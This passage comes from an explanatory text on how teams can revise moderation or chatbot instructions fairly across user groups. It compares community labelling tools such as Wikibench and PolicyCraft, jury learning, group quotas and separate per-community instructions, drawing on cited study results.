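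As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues train for the worst plausible mixture of users instead of the actual one. The training ignores cases with small errors and gives extra weight to those with large ones. It needs a guess at the size of the smallest group but no information about who belongs to it. Among people typing African American English, this method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would continue using the system from 0.70 to 0.85, while results for the others got slightly worse. A team revising an instruction could similarly start with its worst failures and look for what the affected customers have in common. It should check the labels first, because Hashimoto and colleagues warn that noisy or malicious data can look just like data from a badly served minority.

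### Letting the people affected decide

Separate scores for each group help only if the labels are right for that group. If outsiders label harmless phrases in a dialect as toxic, a filter that removes those phrases will score well. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem and describes a system that lets a community build its own test set. On Wikipedia, where software flags edits that may damage an article, the system lets editors choose edits, label them individually and discuss them. Anyone can change an edit's main label, which is supposed to reflect consensus and need not follow the majority.

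Twelve Wikipedians used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. They soon disagreed about whether adding too many links "damages" an article, and they rewrote the definition of damage to exclude edits that make an article neither better nor worse. Wikibench lets people mark a label as low-confidence. When labellers disagree and are unsure, the case is probably ambiguous, but if they are confident, they probably hold different standards, and a clearer rule won't satisfy everyone.

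The developers of a new model had tested it against past reversals of edits and found it better than the old one. The old model did better on the labels the community made with Wikibench, with a 0.84 chance of ranking a damaging edit above a harmless one, compared with 0.79 for the new model. One reason for the different results is that editors reverse edits for reasons other than damage. The study also compared Wikibench with Wikipedia's earlier labelling tool, in which one person labels each edit alone. Five other Wikipedians discussed 33 edits whose labels differed between the two tools, and their conclusions tended to match the Wikibench labels.

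All 12 participants had experience checking other people's edits. Newcomers whose edits the software might wrongly flag were not specifically represented. One participant worried that less experienced editors would defer to senior ones because everyone could see who had given each label. Having editors label before they see each other's answers would reduce this, just as labelling before seeing a model's answers reduces the model's influence. The researchers offered each participant $150, or about $2.40 per edit if everyone accepted.

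*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses discussion of cases to revise the rules. Users vote on whether a concrete case should be allowed, regardless of the current policy. If the vote contradicts the policy attached to the case, the system suggests an edit to that policy. Voting on cases separates people who dislike a rule's wording from people who want a different outcome.

Students in two university classes used the system to write rules on generative AI in their courses. Half of each class used a version without the features for cases. The researchers counted a policy as having majority support if upvotes exceeded downvotes by more than half the number of participants.

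| | Class 1, with cases | Class 1, without | Class 2, with cases | Class 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Policies proposed | 19 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
| Policies with majority support | 14 (74%) | 7 (23%) | 8 (73%) | 7 (37%) |
| Average vote entropy | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

An even split has an entropy of 1 here, so the lower figures mean the groups with cases also agreed more. In the second class, though, the group with cases produced only one more well-supported policy than the other group, and most of the difference in percentages came from proposing fewer unpopular ones. Students influence one another's votes, so the study is closer to a comparison of four groups than of 68 independent people. Both instructors had to combine and generalise the policies afterwards, and one found the set written with cases more nuanced but also more redundant. An instruction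 written this way might also accumulate overlapping rules.

Majority support is also a poor test of whether a policy protects a minority. In the bank's example, 90 per cent of customers could vote for the harmful rule because it improves their own results. Voters should look at the results for each group of users before they vote.

*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) uses disagreements between crowdworkers without asking the workers to settle them. The workers label items, explain their labels where they disagree, and sort the disputed items into named groups, much as in structured labelling. The person who commissioned the labels then decides how to label each group, and doesn't need to have written detailed guidelines in advance. This method costs more than ordinary crowdsourcing.

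### Choosing whose labels count

Discussing every new post would take too long. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict how each annotator would label a comment. A moderator then specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example half women, and the system draws matching annotators and combines their predicted votes. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision.

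An ordinary classifier's predictions differed from Black annotators' toxicity ratings by an average of 1.12 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and from Asian annotators' ratings by 0.83. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62, nearly closing the gap between the two groups. Sixteen moderators composed juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data implied, and these juries changed 14 per cent of the classifier's decisions. Whether the changed decisions were better depends on whether one accepts the moderators' choice of jury.

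Group membership explained only part of the improvement. Across all annotators, the ordinary classifier's average error was 0.90. A version given only the annotators' groups reduced it to 0.81, while the full version, also given each individual's past labels, reduced it to 0.61. People in the same demographic group disagree a great deal, and a single "representative" labeller would represent any of these groups poorly.

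Jury learning needs many labels from identifiable people, and personal details they may not want to give. It also produces predicted votes without revising the instruction. A team could still use it to find cases where two groups' predicted votes differ, then ask real members of those groups what the rule should be.

A simpler option is to use quotas. The bank can reserve 50 cases for each group that matters, score the groups separately, and weight the scores by each group's share of customers when it needs an overall figure. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, spend more of the human labelling budget on groups whose views a model predicts least accurately. In tests on politeness and offensiveness, this improved the estimates for those groups compared with uniform sampling. The study estimated people's opinions,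 so it doesn't show that quotas lead to better revisions, but it supports collecting more labels from the groups the model predicts least accurately.

| Remedy | Who makes the final choice | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Whoever commissioned the labels | Usable labels without detailed guidelines | The workers don't set the standard |
| Wikibench | Community members, through discussion | Other editors tended to agree with its labels | Twelve experienced volunteers |
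| PolicyCraft | Group members, by vote | More of the proposed policies won support | A majority can outvote a minority |
| Jury learning | Whoever picks the jury | Smaller errors and a smaller gap between groups | Needs personal data, changes no instruction |
| Group quotas | Whoever is responsible for the policy | Better estimates for groups that models predict badly | Untested in a co-evolution loop |
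| Separate instructions | Each community | Mixed results with added definitions | Many test sets, possible fragmentation |

### One instruction or several

If two communities want different rules, each can have its own instruction. A forum for cancer patients and one for stand-up comedians have little reason to share a policy on dark jokes. Communities would usually share some core rules, such as a ban on threats, and add their own.

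Additions that a community makes to a model's instructions may not work as intended. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts of some systems, and told ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed language was not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.06 for derogatory posts, as well as by 0.13 for reclaimed ones. The model had mainly become more lenient, which could expose the community to more abuse. For two other models, most of the labels that changed became wrong. These models date from around 2024, and newer ones may follow such additions better. A community should test its addition on both posts it wants to keep and posts it wants to remove.

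Separate instructions for each community also multiply the labelling and testing. Ten communities with 50 test cases each need 500 labelled cases, and every change to the shared core has to pass all ten sets. Small communities may not have enough traffic to supply 50 cases or enough people to label them.

A more basic objection to personal and community instructions is that they fragment the rules. The same post may be allowed in one community and forbidden in another, people who belong to both have to learn two sets of rules, and a decision is harder to appeal when nobody can say which instruction applied. Personal filters cause the most fragmentation, since two people reading the same discussion may see different comments. These problems are plausible, but none of the experiments on personal or community instructions measured them. Dividing users into smaller groups doesn't remove disagreement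 either. In the study by He and colleagues, people given the same task and the same tweets agreed poorly on sentiment, and similar differences are likely within any community.

Before splitting an instruction, a team should find out whether the groups want different outcomes or the model makes more mistakes for one of them. The bank's customers who are recent immigrants want the same help with international transfers as everyone else, so they don't need a separate policy. The team should rewrite the rule so that the chatbot recognises a financial question even when the customer doesn't use the product's official name. Comedians and cancer patients, however, may want different decisions about the same joke, and a single instruction would impose one group's standard on the other.

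Deliberation takes too much effort to use for every revision, so a team should save it for rules that confident people disagree about or that would help one group and harm another. For most other revisions, the team can take a quota of cases from each group and have someone read the regressions group by group, which takes far less effort. People from the affected groups should label at least some of those cases, because a labeller who finds a question hard to understand may wrongly agree with the chatbot that it has nothing to do with banking.
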